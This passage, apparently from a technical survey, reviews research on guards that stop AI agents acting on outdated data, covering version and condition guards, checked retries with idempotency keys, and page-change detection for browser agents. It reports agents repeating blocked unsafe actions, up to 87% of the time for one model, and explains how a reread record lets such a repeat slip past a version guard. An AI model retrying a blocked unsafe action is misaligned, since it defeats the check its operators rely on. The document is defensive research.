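In these trials, a blocked agent did not try again. In practice, it could reread the record and retry the action, so a needless block may delay it by only a few seconds. The number of attempts it needs depends on how often the record changes. An agent that takes 6.5 seconds to decide and uses a version guard needs about two attempts if the record changes every ten seconds on average. If the record changes every two seconds on average, the agent needs about 26 attempts, which makes a condition guard much more attractive.

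A change to a fact that an action depends on can be harmless. Lyu and colleagues describe an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100 and then waits for approval. The refund is still allowed if the limit falls to £90, but the agent must not go ahead if the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already paid the refund. Their system, ATR, stores the conditions behind each pending action and retests only those that a change could affect. It can then keep the action, update details such as the customer's name, have the agent plan again, or block the action.

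Lyu and colleagues ran ATR 210,000 times on 15 kinds of change, and it always gave the result the developers had specified. A version guard sent the agent back to replan after all 84,000 safe changes. The test shows that the program follows its rules, but not how often real changes are safe, because the researchers chose the mix of changes.

### Who supplies the version number

A version guard requires the version number of the data the agent saw. The system can record this number when it serves the data, or the model can write it into its request. Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on 3,456 proposals from three small open models. When the guard used the system's record, it let no unsafe writes through, but when it used the model's number, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write.

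The guard can fail if the model reads version 17 of a record but writes the version number as 18. If someone then withdraws approval, the record moves to version 18. The numbers match, so the guard lets the action through.

The error rate depended on how accurately each model copied the version number. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version in 44% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. The error rate for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model was only 0.1%. Larger models may make this mistake rarely, but the system can record the version number itself with almost no overhead, so there is little reason to have the model supply it.

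The models' stated confidence could not replace a guard, because it separated safe actions from unsafe ones only about as well as guessing would (AUROC between 0.40 and 0.57). The models put 87% of their proposals in the top tenth of the confidence scale. A better model might not do much better, because it would not see the information that made an action unsafe.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

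The condition guard let no unsafe writes through because the researchers had told it everything that could make an action unsafe in those trials. They then added five dangers that its conditions didn't mention:

- a new job started to use a file that the agent was about to delete
- an approval expired before the agent granted access
- someone promoted a newer snapshot first
- another replacement of the same password or key was already under way
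- the computing quota ran out before the agent expanded a job

All five got past the guard in every trial. The any-change and version guards stopped three of them, because those changes altered the version of the record the agent was using. Both guards missed the new use of the file and the exhausted quota, which were stored elsewhere in the database. The any-change guard missed them because its counter didn't cover those tables. Such a guard detects only changes to data its designer chose to track.

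This favors the version guard when an action is hard to undo and the record seldom changes. In that case, the guard catches some dangers its designer didn't foresee and rarely blocks an action needlessly. For a record that changes often, the condition guard is better, as long as someone knows which conditions to check.

Adding the missing condition can be difficult. Zheng and colleagues first allowed the deletion only if the database had no recorded use of the file. This check caught uses that the database had already saved, but missed all 100 that another program was saving at the same moment. The repair worked only when both programs had to lock the file's record first. The second program therefore has to take the lock too, which an agent's developer may be unable to arrange.

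A fact stored in a different system is even harder to check. In one of Lyu and colleagues' tests, a refund policy changed after the agent had checked it, but the final guard checked only the order. The refund went through in all 100 runs. When the guard also checked the policy's version in the same step, it blocked all 100. In another test, the researchers randomly removed links between actions and the facts that made them unsafe. With 10% of the links missing, about 10% of the unsafe actions got through, so the guard did not make up for the incomplete record.

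Zheng and colleagues wrote both the guards' conditions and the rules for judging the results, and ran everything on one local database. The zeros in their results show that a guard works when its conditions are complete, but not how often people write complete conditions.

### What agents do after a block

The explanation an agent receives when its action is blocked affects what it does next. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions from four small models in situations where repeating the action could not be safe, and varied the explanation they gave the models.

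| What the agent received | Tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| "The version changed", with the current record | 26.6% |
| "A condition failed", with the current record | 5.2% |
| The name of the failed condition and its current value | 1.6% |

The model Llama 3.2 3B accounts for most of the second figure. It tried again 87% of the time even when given the current record, while the other models did so less than 10% of the time.

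These repeats are more dangerous with a version guard than with a condition guard. When the agent rereads the record, the system stores the new version, so a second attempt can pass even though the snapshot failed validation. The version guard ensures that the agent had access to the latest data, but not that it drew the right conclusion. A condition guard would block the second attempt too.

### When the agent can't tell whether its action worked

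An agent can also lose track of a fact that it changed itself. If a payment goes through but the reply gets lost, the agent may think that nothing has happened and pay again. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, propose checking the outcome before any retry:

1. After an unclear error, the harness waits briefly and looks for the intended effect, such as a record of the payment.
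2. If the effect is there, the harness reports success. If it is missing, the harness repeats the action. If the answer is unclear, it waits and looks again.
3. Every attempt carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat and ignore it.

The researchers tried this with a small Gemini model on two simulated office tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. Each figure comes from 25 runs. The comparison agent had instructions to retry without checking, so the results show the danger of blind retries but not how often an agent would choose to retry blindly.

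The check seems to matter more than the retry. In a separate test on the customer task, blind retrying succeeded in about 58% of runs, checking without ever retrying in 80%, and checking before a retry in 72%. The difference between the last two may be due to chance.

Some duplicates probably remained because the check itself read stale data. Many online systems keep several copies of a record, and a new payment may take a moment to appear in all of them. If the harness checks a copy that doesn't include the payment yet, it sends a second one.

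A well-designed idempotency key can prevent this if the receiving system supports it. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time, so a retry that falls in the next block gets a new key and the system treats it as a new payment. Two identical payments that the user wanted could also get the same key, and only one would go through. Giving each intended payment its own number at the start, and reusing it for every attempt, would avoid both problems.

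### Checking a web page before clicking

Web pages keep changing while an agent decides what to click. An advertisement may load late and move a button, or a price may rise. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they had built and five on real websites. In one case, the agent was to buy a ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had looked.

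All ten agents failed on some of the changes. Agents that clicked on a screen position often hit the wrong thing when the layout moved. Three agents that identified a button by its place in the page's code avoided this, but they still bought at the wrong price because only the number beside the button had changed.

The researchers then added a check to one agent. While the model is processing, a small program records changes to the page's text, structure and layout. If the record shows a relevant change just before the click, the program cancels the click and alerts the user. The agent had gone wrong in all 14 cases before the check was added, and went wrong in none afterward, over ten runs of each. A reminder in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

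The check takes less than 0.05 seconds and leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click. It can't eliminate the gap because browsers can't make a click conditional on what the page shows. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could add this feature, so an agent could send a click together with the button and details it expects to find.

This method resembles the any-change guard and probably shares its weakness. It ignores colour changes, but a rotating advertisement can still stop an unrelated purchase. All 14 cases contained a change that mattered, so the results don't measure how many safe clicks the check would block. The method also monitors only the page. If the shop has raised its price but the page hasn't refreshed, the program can't detect the change, and only a condition in the shop's own system, such as a maximum price, would stop the purchase.

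### Guards and the agent's judgement

Agents sometimes notice such changes without a guard. In *EnvOS*, a test of agents in software that changes as they work, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 book clinic appointments. A session's location changed after the agent had seen it, and a correct booking had to account for the new location. Without help, Opus succeeded in none of 16 tasks. It succeeded in 2 when the confirmation page reminded it to verify the location and linked to the record, and in 15 when the page also displayed the new location.

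The same model did much better with insurance claims, where the limit on a policy changed before the agent approved a payment. For example, if someone claims $900 with a $100 deductible and the limit falls from $1,000 to $600, the right payment falls from $800 to $600. Opus checked the policy again without prompting and got all 10 claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 of 10 right, and 9 of 10 when the approval page showed the current policy.

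The wording of the instructions may explain some of Opus's improvement. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions included no similar hint. The exact success rates are uncertain because there were so few tasks, but an agent that checks reliably in one program may not do so in another.

Showing the agent the current value at the last step is a useful compromise. Nobody has to write down the conditions, and the agent can consider details that a fixed rule would miss. But the value can still change while the model reads the page, and the check works only if the model acts on what it reads.

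Guards are more dependable, but somebody has to turn the reasons for an action into tests a computer can run. This is easy for "the refund is within the limit" and hard for "the customer still wants a replacement". A model could draft the conditions, but Lyu and colleagues say that developers should not trust a drafted condition until it corresponds to a test the system can run. They have not measured how often a model would leave out a condition. A sensible division would have the agent judge whether an action is a good idea and the guard enforce the few conditions that must always hold.

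Many actions also can't include a guard. An email server has no option to deliver a message only if an order is still open. A payment company may accept an idempotency key, which prevents a duplicate payment but doesn't check whether the money is still owed. The harness can hold the email or payment and check the facts just before releasing it, much as a hook can check software versions before an agent writes a file. But the facts can still change in the short time between that check and the action.

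Lyu and colleagues recommend refusing to take an irreversible action if the receiving system can't test the relevant facts. That is reasonable for a large payment. For ordinary email, it would block almost every message that depends on a fact stored elsewhere, even though checking that fact just before sending would nearly always catch a mistake.

Sometimes the agent can keep the fact from changing instead. Lyu and colleagues mention reservations, which hold something for one user for a limited time. If a company sets aside £80 of its refund budget before the agent asks for approval, no other worker can spend that money while the manager decides. The reservation should expire so that an agent that stops halfway doesn't keep the money out of use indefinitely.
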